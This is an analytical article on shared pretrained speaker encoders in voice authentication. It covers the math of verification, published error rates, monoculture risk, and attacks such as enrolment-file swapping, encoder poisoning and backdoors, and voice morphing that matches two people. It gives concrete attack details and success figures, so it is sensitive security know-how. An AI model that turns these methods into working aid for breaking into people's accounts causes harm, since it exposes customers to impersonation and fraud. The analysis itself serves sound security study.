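# Pretrained speaker-embedding models as a shared weakness in voice authentication systems

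## How voice authentication works when it is built on a downloaded speaker model

Voice authentication uses a person's voice to confirm a claimed identity. Engineers usually call the task speaker verification, to distinguish it from speaker identification (picking one speaker out of a group) and speech recognition (turning speech into text). Telephone banks, access-control systems and voice assistants use it. A modern system uses a neural network, called the encoder, to convert a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the speaker embedding. The encoder should produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people.

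Training a good encoder takes speech from thousands of people and a lot of computing. Research groups and companies give away trained encoders, so a developer can download one and build a login service around it. If several services use the same encoder, an attacker who tampers with it before release or studies a public copy may be able to reuse that work against many of them. Whether the attack works against a particular service depends on how that service uses the encoder.

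### From recording to decision

Suppose a customer phones a bank, gives an account number and speaks for four seconds. Software first cuts the recording into short, overlapping frames and measures each frame's energy in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced to roughly match how people hear pitch. Engineers call these measurements filter-bank features. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) uses a common setting of 80 bands and 25-millisecond frames, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. At that setting, four seconds of speech produce about 400 frames, or about 32,000 numbers.

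The encoder reduces those numbers to a few hundred. *Advancing speaker embedding learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes most speaker encoders as sharing a design in which several layers process the frames, a pooling layer merges them all into one summary, and one or two more layers follow. Because of the pooling, a two-second recording and a ten-second one produce embeddings of the same length.

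The service then compares the new embedding with the customer's template, which it made when the customer signed up. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the vectors point the same way. If it exceeds a threshold, the service accepts the speaker.

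In a simplified example with three coordinates, a customer enrolls with two recordings, which the encoder converts to (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their average is (0.7, 0.7, 0), and dividing by its length gives the template (0.707, 0.707, 0). At login the customer has a cold and a poor phone connection, and the new embedding is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Its similarity to the template is 0.707 × 0.6 + 0.707 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.48, or about 0.88. A stranger who gives the same account number produces (0, 0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.42. A threshold of 0.6 accepts the customer and rejects the stranger, while 0.9 would reject both and 0.4 would accept both.

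The threshold is set for each deployment, meaning one service with its own users and settings, and is not fixed by the encoder. SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, has a default of 0.25 that developers can change. That would be far too low for the toy example, but unrelated vectors with hundreds of coordinates tend to be nearly perpendicular, so their cosine is near zero.

Deployments can also differ in how they calculate and adjust the score. Some replace the cosine with a statistical model of speaker variation, and some rescale each score against a set of other speakers. In *Kiwano*, an open toolkit for speaker verification, Rouvier and Bousquet (2026) cut one encoder's error rate from 0.46% to 0.34% by adjusting the scores without changing the encoder's weights. Two services with identical encoders may therefore give different answers to the same recording.

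### Measuring the errors

A false acceptance occurs when the service admits the wrong person, and a false rejection occurs when it turns away the right one. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and it lets researchers compare encoders with a single number.

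The Swiss research institute Idiap tested a downloaded encoder, with no further training, on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube on which most of the field reports its results. Idiap's documentation page *VoxCeleb Dataset* reports that the encoder wrongly accepted 189 of 18,860 impostor attempts and wrongly rejected 189 of 18,860 genuine ones, an equal error rate of 1.0%.

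A bank would be unlikely to choose that operating point, since it lets in one impostor in a hundred. In 2023, *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, described a draft in which the US standards agency NIST tightened its permitted false match rate for biometrics from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. On Idiap's list, the stricter figure would allow a single false acceptance. To meet it, a bank would have to raise the threshold, which would reject more customers. The impostors in such tests are also just other people talking, with no effort to pass as the customer, so an equal error rate can't be used to estimate how well a system resists someone who is trying to get in.

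### Deep Speaker

Li, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu introduced the encoder Deep Speaker in a 2017 paper of the same name. It makes a good running example because its design is simple and security researchers have attacked it, for example in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (Li, Baird and Lin, 2022).

The network's input is 64 filter-bank energies per frame, arranged in a grid of time against frequency. Convolutional layers slide small filters across this grid. Four of them move their filters two cells at a time, and each halves the grid in both directions. The 64 bands shrink to 4 while the number of filters grows from 64 to 512, which leaves 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers for every remaining time step. Three residual blocks follow each of the four layers. A residual block adds its own input to its output, h = F(x) + x, so it only has to compute a correction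 to that input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The network then averages over time, maps the 2,048 averages to 512 numbers and scales the result to length 1. It has about 24 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

Training uses triplets of recordings: an anchor, a positive from the same speaker, and a negative from someone else. Write s_ap for the similarity of anchor and positive, s_an for that of anchor and negative, and α for a safety margin. The triplet loss, which training tries to make small, is the sum over all triplets of

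max(0, s_an − s_ap + α)

Baidu's team set α to 0.1. If the positive scores 0.70 and the negative 0.65, the loss is 0.65 − 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.05, and training shifts the weights to draw the anchor towards its own speaker and away from the other. If the negative scores only 0.40, the expression in the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect. As training goes on, more triplets stop having an effect, so the team searched for hard negatives across all the processors working on a batch. The search found a hard negative 29% of the time with one processor's share of the data and 51% of the time with sixteen processors' shares.

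Some papers write the same loss with squared distances. For vectors of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the two versions rank pairs identically. The survey *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (2020) also notes this equivalence.

Deep Speaker reached an equal error rate of 2.23% with one enrolment recording on 200 Mandarin speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 13.79% for an older statistical baseline. Averaging the embeddings of two recordings lowered the error to 1.39%, and averaging five lowered it to 1.13%, so most of the gain came from the second recording. Li and colleagues at Baidu noted that long enrolment would burden users for little benefit.

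A developer who looks for Deep Speaker today may well find someone else's version of Baidu's model, so a finding about "Deep Speaker" may concern weights that Baidu never produced. One developer calls their version unofficial and warns, in a README reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, that it performs worse on noisy recordings because it was trained on clean speech. *Deep Speaker*, a re-implementation by the developer Walleclipse, reports an equal error rate of about 5% on LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings.

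### The encoders that have largely replaced it

ECAPA-TDNN, from 2020, applies convolutions over time and gives more weight to informative channels and frames. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports error rates on the standard VoxCeleb1 list of 8.8% for the older statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN. The paper uses ECAPA-TDNN in its own experiments, although better encoders existed, because it is easy to obtain through SpeechBrain. ResNet models use very deep stacks of residual blocks, a design borrowed from image recognition. Most of these encoders learn by classifying the speakers in the training set, with a margin between classes, whereas Deep Speaker used triplets.

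WavLM is a general speech model that its developers trained on unlabelled audio to predict hidden stretches of speech and recover speech from noise. For speaker verification, engineers usually add a smaller speaker network, often an ECAPA-TDNN, which takes WavLM's output in place of filter-bank features. The encoder then has two parts, which can come from different suppliers.

Yakovlev and Okhotnikov list equal error rates for all of these families with VoxCeleb2, a larger sister collection of 5,994 speakers, as the labelled training data:

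| Encoder | Weights (millions) | Standard VoxCeleb1 list | Hard VoxCeleb1 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, small version | 6.2 | 0.94% | 2.20% |
| ResNet293 | 28.6 | 0.53% | 1.30% |
| WavLM-based | 324 | 0.52% | 1.34% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0, another general speech model | 587 | 0.38% | 1.06% |
| ReDimNet2-B6, their own design | 12.3 | 0.29% | 0.99% |

*Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports an error rate of 0.12% on the standard list, using more labelled speech and adjusted scores.

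Error rates elsewhere are much higher. On the 800 pairs of real recordings in *VIPBench* (2026), ECAPA-TDNN and three other public encoders had equal error rates of 1.5% to 1.9%. Rouvier and Bousquet trained a 200-layer ResNet that scored 0.50% on VoxCeleb1 and 10.27% on CN-Celeb, a set of Chinese recordings from many settings. In *Speaker Verification Under Real Classroom Conditions for English Speech* (2026), an off-the-shelf ECAPA-TDNN averaged 20.26% on children and adults talking over background babble. Short recordings also raise error rates. The WavLM system in *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) had an error rate of 0.97% on full recordings, while a version built for short clips still had 8.3% on one second of speech. A service that asks for a brief phrase over a phone line will probably have higher error rates than those in the table.

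### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained from scratch

A developer can use the downloaded encoder unchanged (a frozen encoder), train it further on their own recordings (fine-tuning), or take only the published design and train it starting from random weights (training from scratch).

Baidu's team tested all of these on English speech from online crowd workers. Deep Speaker trained from scratch on 2,174 of them had an equal error rate of 3.41%. The encoder trained only on Mandarin had a rate of 5.92% when frozen and 2.68% after fine-tuning on the English recordings. On very short recordings of a Mandarin wake phrase, where training data were scarcer, the frozen encoder had a lower error rate (3.62%) than the model trained from scratch (4.10%), and the fine-tuned encoder again had the lowest (2.83%).

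Developers are tempted to start from a downloaded model, partly because training one can take so long. One training run of the 200-layer ResNet took Rouvier and Bousquet 79 hours on a supercomputer, while using a frozen encoder takes a few lines of code. Developers download SpeechBrain's encoder from the page *Speaker Verification with ECAPA-TDNN embeddings on Voxceleb*, which has instructions for running it as it is and for retraining it from scratch. The SpeechBrain team gives no warranty there for other datasets. Researchers also use such models unchanged. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026), for example, uses a public SpeechBrain encoder as a baseline and averages its embeddings over several recordings.

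Fine-tuning does not always help. In *ReDimNet2+* (2026), fine-tuning a public checkpoint on one additional corpus made it worse on clean VoxCeleb1 speech. A longer training programme with several corpora lowered its equal error rate from 1.60% to 0.35%.

In a two-part encoder, "frozen" may describe only the downloaded part. *Manifold-Constrained Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.85% with WavLM frozen and 0.38% with all 316 million of its weights fine-tuned, but the speaker network on top was trained even when WavLM was frozen. Other methods keep the original weights and train a small addition. LoRA, which adds a correction made from two narrow matrices to selected weight matrices, reaches 0.65% with about 2 million trainable parameters. Jin and colleagues' own method reaches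 0.66% with only 2,864. A company can therefore truthfully say that it fine-tuned its encoder when nearly everything it downloaded is unchanged, so that statement alone doesn't establish whether a flaw in the download survives.

### What enrolment changes, and where an attacker can act

Enrolling a customer normally does not change the encoder's weights. When Li, Baird and Lin signed up for two commercial assistants, Amazon's Alexa asked for four spoken phrases and Apple's Siri for three. They write that such systems do not retrain the network at enrolment, because a new user would otherwise have to wait for a long optimisation to finish. The service instead computes embeddings from the phrases and stores them, usually averaged into a template of a few hundred numbers. If an operator later retrains the encoder on customers' recordings, however, the enrolment audio becomes training data.

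*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood et al., 2025) divides the life of a voice authentication system into training, enrolment and recognition. An attacker can act in any of these phases, and the reach of the attack depends on the phase.

Before the encoder is released, an attacker who can alter its training recordings or their labels can poison it, training it to behave in a way the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the audio contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. An attacker might also change the published weights directly. Either way, the file that developers download contains the change.

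An attacker who can slip recordings into a customer's enrolment can make the service average two people's voices into that customer's template. The encoder still works as designed, and other accounts are unaffected.

At login, the attacker controls only the sound the service receives. That sound may be a replayed recording, a synthetic copy of the customer's voice, or speech with small calculated alterations that push its embedding towards the customer's template. A public encoder is most useful for making altered speech, because the attacker can run it on their own computer as a surrogate model for the service's encoder and measure the effect of each alteration before trying it on the service. The attacker still cannot see the template, the service's threshold, or any separate detector for synthetic speech.

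## Why one flaw in a shared encoder can reach many services

Write f for the encoder, so that f(x) is the embedding of recording x. Service i stores a template t(i, u) for user u and has its own threshold θ(i). It accepts x as user u when

cos(f(x), t(i, u)) ≥ θ(i)

The encoder f is the only part common to every service that runs the same frozen download. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a distance must fall below the threshold.

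If every service uses the same encoder f, a recording has the same embedding at all of them. An attacker might then play one recording to every service where the victim has an account. If a weakness in f also lets the attacker move an embedding towards a chosen person's with little computation, they might repeat the calculation for each new victim. This is much easier than finding a single recording that matches many people.

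### How far a match carries

Suppose a recording has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with a customer's template at bank A. The customer also has an account at bank B, which uses the same encoder but made its template from different recordings. The recording's score at bank B depends on how close the two templates are.

Stan (2023), in *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, ran six public encoders as downloaded on recordings of 46 people reading the same sentences. With SpeechBrain's encoder, two recordings of the same person had an average cosine of 0.64. A template averages several recordings, which cancels some of the variation, so two templates of the same person are closer together than two single recordings. If any two of a person's recordings have cosine ρ, two templates made from m recordings each have a cosine of mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). For three recordings that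 is 1.92 / 2.28, or about 0.84.

If the attacker's recording and template B differ from template A in unrelated directions, the cosine at bank B is 0.80 × 0.84, or about 0.67. If they differ in opposite directions, the angles add up to about 70 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.35.

Hwang and colleagues give thresholds for five public speaker models. If their distance is one minus the cosine, the thresholds at the equal error rate correspond to cosines of 0.33 to 0.39, and the stricter thresholds, which minimise a weighted sum of error rates, correspond to 0.45 to 0.51. A recording with a cosine of 0.67 would pass at all of these thresholds, while one with a cosine of 0.35 would pass only at some of the equal-error-rate thresholds.

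### What breaks the link

A stricter threshold can stop many attacks. In one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had no recording of the victim but could see the similarity score after each of 50 attempts, and then synthesised a single recording. Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold cut the attack's success rate from 91.65% to 59.83% against one model and from 62.23% to 19.86% against another. A longer version of the attack, which adjusted its audio after each round of scores, succeeded every time at both thresholds, and the strict one only raised the average number of attempts from about 300 to about 800. A strict threshold therefore gives much less protection at a service that reveals its scores.

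Enrolment audio and channels also differ. Stan found that a simple classifier could tell from an embedding whether the speaker had recorded in a studio or at home, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.87 to 0.95. Templates made over a phone line and in an app are therefore probably further apart than the 0.84 above. The channel changes the attacker's recording too. Service i computes f(c(x)), where c stands for its phone line, compression and noise, so even services with identical encoders may compute different embeddings.

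Services can also differ in how they score voices. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) notes that cosine scoring needs no training. Some services instead use a statistical model that does, so two banks that train it on different speech will have different rules for acceptance.

Fine-tuning gives each service its own version of the common f, but the versions may remain similar. According to the survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), the feature extractor stays close to the public original even after a developer retrains the whole model on new data. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tested this with image encoders and found that an attack built on the public encoder still worked well after users had fine-tuned the encoder. The paper attributes this to how little the weights changed. Speaker encoders may change more. Fine-tuning on English cut the error rate of Baidu's Mandarin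 encoder by more than half, so its embeddings must have changed considerably.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret may not help much. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) presents a way to identify which public model a deployed model came from, using test inputs that work on every model derived from the same public model.

A service may also run a separate check for synthetic or replayed speech, so that a recording has to pass both tests. Hwang and colleagues tried one deepfake detector, which flagged their audio less often than speech from an ordinary synthesiser, but they caution that this was a single configuration. They did not try to get past liveness detection, which looks for signs of a live speaker, and they regard it as a strong defence. However, services that download the same detector share a second component besides the encoder.

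### Can one recording match everyone?

The most damaging recording would be one that every service accepts for every customer. Master voices (recordings built to match many people) and the MasterKey backdoor are attempts at something close to this, but the geometry of the embedding space limits how far they can succeed.

Let v be the recording's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let t₁ to tₙ be templates of length 1 from any number of services. Suppose v has cosine at least s with every template, where s is positive. Adding up the templates gives a vector T, and v · T is at least ns. Since v has length 1, v · T cannot exceed the length of T, so ‖T‖ ≥ ns. Multiplying out ‖T‖² gives n, from each template with itself, plus n(n − 1) times the mean cosine between different templates. Call that mean c. Then n + n(n − 1)c ≥ n²s², and therefore

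c ≥ (ns² − 1) / (n − 1)

For s = 0.75, two templates need a cosine of only 0.125, which is ordinary for two strangers. Ten templates need a mean of 0.51, and a thousand need 0.56. As n grows, the requirement approaches s²:

| Score with every template | Mean cosine needed between templates, for large n |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |

Real embedding spaces are much less crowded than the last row requires. Stan's six encoders had mean cosines of 0.107 to 0.195 between different speakers. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports a mean of 0.09 for 100 random pairs from LibriSpeech, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17. A universal match at 0.75 is not possible on encoders like these.

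A universal match is harder to rule out at lower thresholds. SpeechBrain's encoder had a mean cosine of 0.122 in Stan's test, and averaging three recordings per template would raise this to about 0.16. In a large population with that mean, no vector can score above 0.40 (the square root of 0.16) with everyone. That rules out a universal match at a threshold of 0.45, but not at SpeechBrain's default of 0.25. Reaching 0.40 would still require every template to be equally close to the vector, and the attacker would need a sound that the encoder turns into that vector. Matching a large group is easier than matching everyone. Among women alone, the same encoder's mean cosine was higher, at 0.188.

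The limit also applies to a tampered encoder. An encoder computes f(x) without access to the template, so a backdoor can't steer the embedding towards whichever customer the caller claims to be. It can only map audio containing the trigger to a point in the embedding space that the attacker chose in advance. An attacker could try to cluster all speakers around that point, but this would probably raise ordinary error rates, and a routine test might reveal the problem.

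Rescaling scores against a set of other speakers makes universal matches even harder. *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020), the paper that introduced that encoder, uses 1,000 comparison speakers for the VoxCeleb tests. Part of the adjustment subtracts the recording's average score with the comparison speakers and divides by the spread of those scores. If a genuine customer scores 0.65 with the template and averages 0.10 with the comparison speakers, with a spread of 0.10, the adjusted score is 5.5. A universal recording that scores 0.45 with the template and averages 0.40 with the comparison speakers, with the same spread, gets 0.5.

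### Twenty services, each with a 5% chance of a flaw

Suppose 20 services each have a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If each service has its own encoder and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all 20 use one encoder and a flaw in it defeats them all, that chance is 5%, but the expected number of failures is still one.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the shared encoder has a 10% chance of having a flaw and, if it does, differences in thresholds, channels and fine-tuning protect each service half the time. Each service still has a 5% chance of failing.

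| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw, all exposed | One shared flaw, each exposed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one fails | 64% | 5% | 10% |
| At least ten fail | about 1 in 90 million | 5% | 6% |
| All 20 fail | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% | about 1 in 10 million |

The local differences make a total failure very unlikely, but they leave a 6% chance that at least half the services fail together. A regulator who asks only whether one attack could defeat every service would miss most of this risk.

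*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) treats the same problem in general form. If k models train on independent samples and each gets a given input wrong with probability q, the chance that all of them do is qᵏ. If they share a pretrained backbone, q depends on that backbone, and the chance is the average of qᵏ over the possible backbones. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the kth power of the average q. Repeating the fine-tuning cannot, in general, correct errors caused by the backbone.

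Whether sharing is worse depends on whose position is considered. A single bank has a 5% chance of failure in every column. An attacker who wants to break into any one bank would prefer independent encoders, because at least one of the 20 is probably weak, while an attacker who wants to rob customers of many banks at once would prefer a shared encoder. Sharing also matters to a customer whose identity several services confirm by voice, because a second check that uses the same encoder adds little protection.

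### Research on algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They start from a farming analogy long used in computer security, in which one pathogen can destroy a crop of identical plants, but they show that monoculture can do harm even without a pathogen. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool, and each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. They prove that both firms may rationally choose the shared ranking even though the two would make better hires overall with separate rankings, because a second independent ranking adds information that reusing the shared one doesn't.

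That theorem depends on firms competing for candidates, and banks do not compete for the voices they check. The farming analogy fits better because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that cause every service using an encoder to fail.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all systems fail a person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For two systems that each fail 5% of people, the ratio is 1 if the failures are independent and 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20 if both fail the same people.

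In experiments on credit, census and similar records, models trained on the same sample usually shared more failures than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. On two image tasks, detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, frozen encoders shared more failures than fine-tuned ones, as predicted. But models trained from scratch shared the most, perhaps because they had learned quirks of their single training dataset. On text, frozen encoders again shared more failures than fine-tuned ones. A method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged led to about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the share of weights a developer changes is a poor guide to whether services will fail together.

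These were ordinary mistakes, with no attacker searching for inputs that defeat every system. The models also performed different tasks, whereas voice authentication services all perform the same one, so sharing an encoder could well affect them more. Given the result for models trained from scratch, a bank that trains its own encoder on VoxCeleb, as much of the field does, may still share errors with others that used the same recordings.

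In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how researchers measure monoculture. They re-examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the agreement within that family looked like noise, but it became visible as they added more varied models. The same problem would arise in voice authentication. If two services accept the same impostor, their shared encoder may be at fault, or the impostor may simply sound like the customer. To tell which, researchers would need to compare services that use different encoders.

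Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that most objections to monoculture are weak. Their main reply to the fear of exclusion is that, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also reassuring about hiring, giving a tight bound on how much overall welfare can suffer.

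Logins have no such fixed number, so one bank admitting an impostor doesn't reduce how many another can admit. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a rule closer to voice authentication, in which every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They accept that a candidate would then have a better chance of being hired somewhere if the firms used different algorithms. The 64% in the table above is the corresponding chance for an impostor trying many banks. Their defence of monoculture in hiring therefore doesn't settle the question for authentication, where both the number and timing of break-ins matter.

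They also doubt that separate algorithms make independent errors, since developers train them on overlapping data. If they are right, the column for independent flaws overstates what different encoders would achieve.

### The case for sharing

The calculation above used the same 5% chance of a flaw for a shared encoder and a private one. In practice, an encoder's popularity could raise or lower that chance. Common software attracts more attackers, and infections spread faster among its users (Freedom to Tinker blog, 2004). However, Schneier (2010) argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that a single operating system secured by experts is far safer than two run by less expert staff, and that two or three alternatives provide little of the diversity that protects a natural population. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) considered the usual warning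 about monocultures an oversimplification. They recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software introduces differences between copies of the same program.

Many people can examine a public encoder, and they may find problems that a small team working on a private model would miss. If this lowered the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of failures among the 20 services would drop from 1 to 0.2, although there would still be a 1% chance of all 20 failing together. Hedden and Raghavan similarly suggest that faults such as discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from a single algorithm.

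Like a flaw, a repair to a shared encoder can reach the models built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who use a public image encoder to build attacks on any model derived from it, even after fine-tuning. Its proposed defence hardens the encoder once and aims to protect many uses without retraining for each.

Repairing a shared encoder is more complicated than an ordinary software update because the repaired encoder produces different embeddings, so the old templates may no longer match new recordings of the same customers. Each service has to remake its templates from the original enrolment audio, but Hwang and colleagues note that services often keep only the templates because of privacy rules. A bank without the audio would have to ask its customers to enrol again. Any bank that had fine-tuned the old encoder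 would first have to fine-tune the repaired one.

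## Experiments that insert an attacker's recordings at enrolment

An attacker who replaces some of a customer's enrolment recordings may get the account to open for both the customer's voice and the attacker's, even when nobody has tampered with the encoder.

### Replacing half of a customer's recordings

Li and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested this attack on two encoders, Deep Speaker and one they call VGG. Their attacker intercepts the connection between a new customer and the service, for instance through a flaw in a home router, and replaces half of the customer's audio files with recordings of the attacker's own voice. The attacker does not need to know the encoder's weights, and the inserted files are ordinary speech with no calculated alterations. The attack counts as a success only if both the attacker and the customer can log in afterwards, since a customer who was locked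 out would notice.

The team took ten recordings from each of 2,338 readers in LibriSpeech, training their encoders on 1,172 of the readers and evaluating on the other 1,166. They also used VoxCeleb, which has 7,245 speakers and more background noise.

In a second version of the attack, the attacker also places their own recordings in the encoder's training data under other speakers' names. The triplet loss then pulls the embeddings of the attacker and those speakers together, as if they were all the same person. The team expected this to make the attacker's voice something like a master key. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training accounts, then swapped the enrolment files as before.

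| Encoder (LibriSpeech) | Attack success rate, clean encoder | Attack success rate, 10% of accounts poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| VGG | 88.5% | 79.5% |

Almost all of the attack's success came from swapping the files. Poisoning the training data raised the success rate by about five percentage points for Deep Speaker but lowered it by nine for VGG, so it did not reliably help.

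The team always combined the poisoned encoder with swapped enrolment files, so the results don't show whether the attacker could have entered accounts with untouched files. For a shared download, this untested case is the most important one. The team also trained all the encoders themselves and did not set up several services that shared one.

### Why a clean encoder is enough

The attack works against clean encoders because the system averages the enrolment embeddings to make a template. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) also describes averaging as the usual method.

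Let a be the customer's embedding and b the attacker's, both of length 1, and let c be the cosine between them. The average points in the same direction as a + b, and

‖a + b‖² = 1 + 1 + 2c = 2(1 + c)

The product of a with a + b is 1 + c. Dividing by the length of a + b gives the customer's cosine with the template:

cos(a, a + b) = (1 + c) / √(2(1 + c)) = √((1 + c) / 2)

By symmetry, the attacker's cosine is the same. If the encoder gives the two voices orthogonal embeddings, c is 0 and each person's cosine with the template is √0.5, or about 0.71. With c = 0.125, each cosine is √0.5625 = 0.75, which agrees with the earlier limit for a recording that matches two templates.

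Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, give the same result for face recognition. If two embeddings are an angle θ apart, the point halfway between them has a cosine similarity of cos(θ/2) with each, and no other point has a higher minimum similarity to the two. They tested 506 pairs of similar-looking people on three face recognition systems, with thresholds set for a false match rate below 0.1%. The halfway point matched both people in every pair on all three systems.

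An attacker passes a threshold t when √((1 + c) / 2) is at least t, that is, when c is at least 2t² − 1. *Voice Morphing* (Pani, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) found that SpeechBrain's ECAPA-TDNN needed a threshold of 0.46 to keep false matches on LibriSpeech to 0.1%. At that threshold c only has to exceed −0.58, which it does for almost every pair of voices. The older x-vector encoder needed a threshold of 0.96, which requires c to be at least 0.84. Its threshold has to be that high because it gives strangers high cosines too, so the safety of a threshold has to be judged against the scores that the same encoder gives to unrelated people.

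Real recordings of one person also differ from each other, which the simple formula ignores. Suppose two recordings of the same person typically have cosine ρ, and k of the n enrolment files are the attacker's. A new recording of the attacker then has a typical cosine with the template of

[kρ + (n − k)c] / √(n + [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)]ρ + 2k(n − k)c)

Swapping k and n − k in the numerator gives the customer's cosine. Stan's measurements on SpeechBrain's encoder put ρ at 0.64 and c at 0.122. With ten enrolment files, as in the Vanderbilt experiments, the results are:

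| Attacker's files out of ten | Attacker's typical score | Customer's typical score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If an attacker replaces half the enrolment files, both the attacker and the real user score above all the thresholds from Hwang and colleagues (0.33 to 0.51). Replacing only one or two files out of ten would usually fail. A short enrolment is easier to corrupt, because replacing one file out of three gives the attacker a score of about 0.40.

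Individual recordings score above or below these typical values, so some attacks should fail even with half the files replaced. That may be why the Vanderbilt success rates were below 100%. Li and colleagues do not give the acceptance threshold they used, so their 88% can't be checked against the formula.

The derivation also depends on averaging. Some services instead keep the enrolment recordings separate and compare a login with each one. If such a service accepts the best match, a single inserted recording is enough, because the attacker only has to match their own voice. If it requires a match with most of the recordings, an attacker who replaced half of them should fail.

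### What a shared encoder adds to the attack

The attack should work on any encoder that separates speakers well, provided the service averages the embeddings, so an attacker gains almost nothing when the target uses a popular pretrained encoder. They have to intercept each customer's enrolment separately, and corrupting a customer's template at one bank has no effect on that customer's template at another. Of the attacks on voice authentication, this one is the weakest evidence that the same work can defeat many services.

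The encoder matters much more when the attacker has to find the halfway point without the service's help. Pani and colleagues did this with voice morphing, which here means synthesising one recording to match two people. They averaged two people's embeddings from an encoder called DeepTalk and used a speech synthesiser to turn the average into audio. They tested the audio on two other encoders, ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, using 43 pairs of people chosen for their similar voices. At a false match rate of 0.1%, 60.4% of the morphs matched both people on at least one of these two encoders, but only 7.6% did so on both. At 1%, the figures were 92.0% and 52.7%.

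Kelly and colleagues found a similar drop with faces. They trained a network to produce images that one recognition system would place halfway between two people, and these images matched both people every time on that system. On two systems not used in training, the images matched both people in 33.6% and 47.9% of cases, although the true halfway point worked every time on both. An attacker who swaps enrolment files avoids this drop because the service computes the average with its own encoder.

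Morphing now requires much less speech and training. Pani and colleagues needed about 30 minutes of speech from each person and eight to ten hours of fine-tuning for every pair. In *VoxMorph* (2026), Krishnamurthy and Rattani needed as little as five seconds per person and no further training. They tested morphs of 500 random same-gender pairs on Resemblyzer, an open-source speaker encoder. With one to two minutes of speech per person, 67.8% of the morphs matched both people at a false match rate of 0.01%, and 97.2% did at 0.1%.

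Results in the same paper hint that the attack works better when the attacker's encoder shares the target's design. The morphing system uses one encoder for speaking style and another for vocal identity. With a single clip per person, it succeeded in 60.6% of cases at the strictest setting when the style encoder was a GE2E model, and in about 48% when Krishnamurthy and Rattani replaced it with ECAPA-TDNN or either of two general speech models. The target, Resemblyzer, is also a GE2E encoder, so part of the 12-point advantage may come from that match. Tests on a second target would be needed to tell whether GE2E is simply better at capturing style.

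A customer can also help an attacker enrol a morph. Pani and colleagues give the example of an online language exam, where a candidate enrols a blend of their own voice and an accomplice's. The exam provider's template then matches both people, so the accomplice can later take the test.

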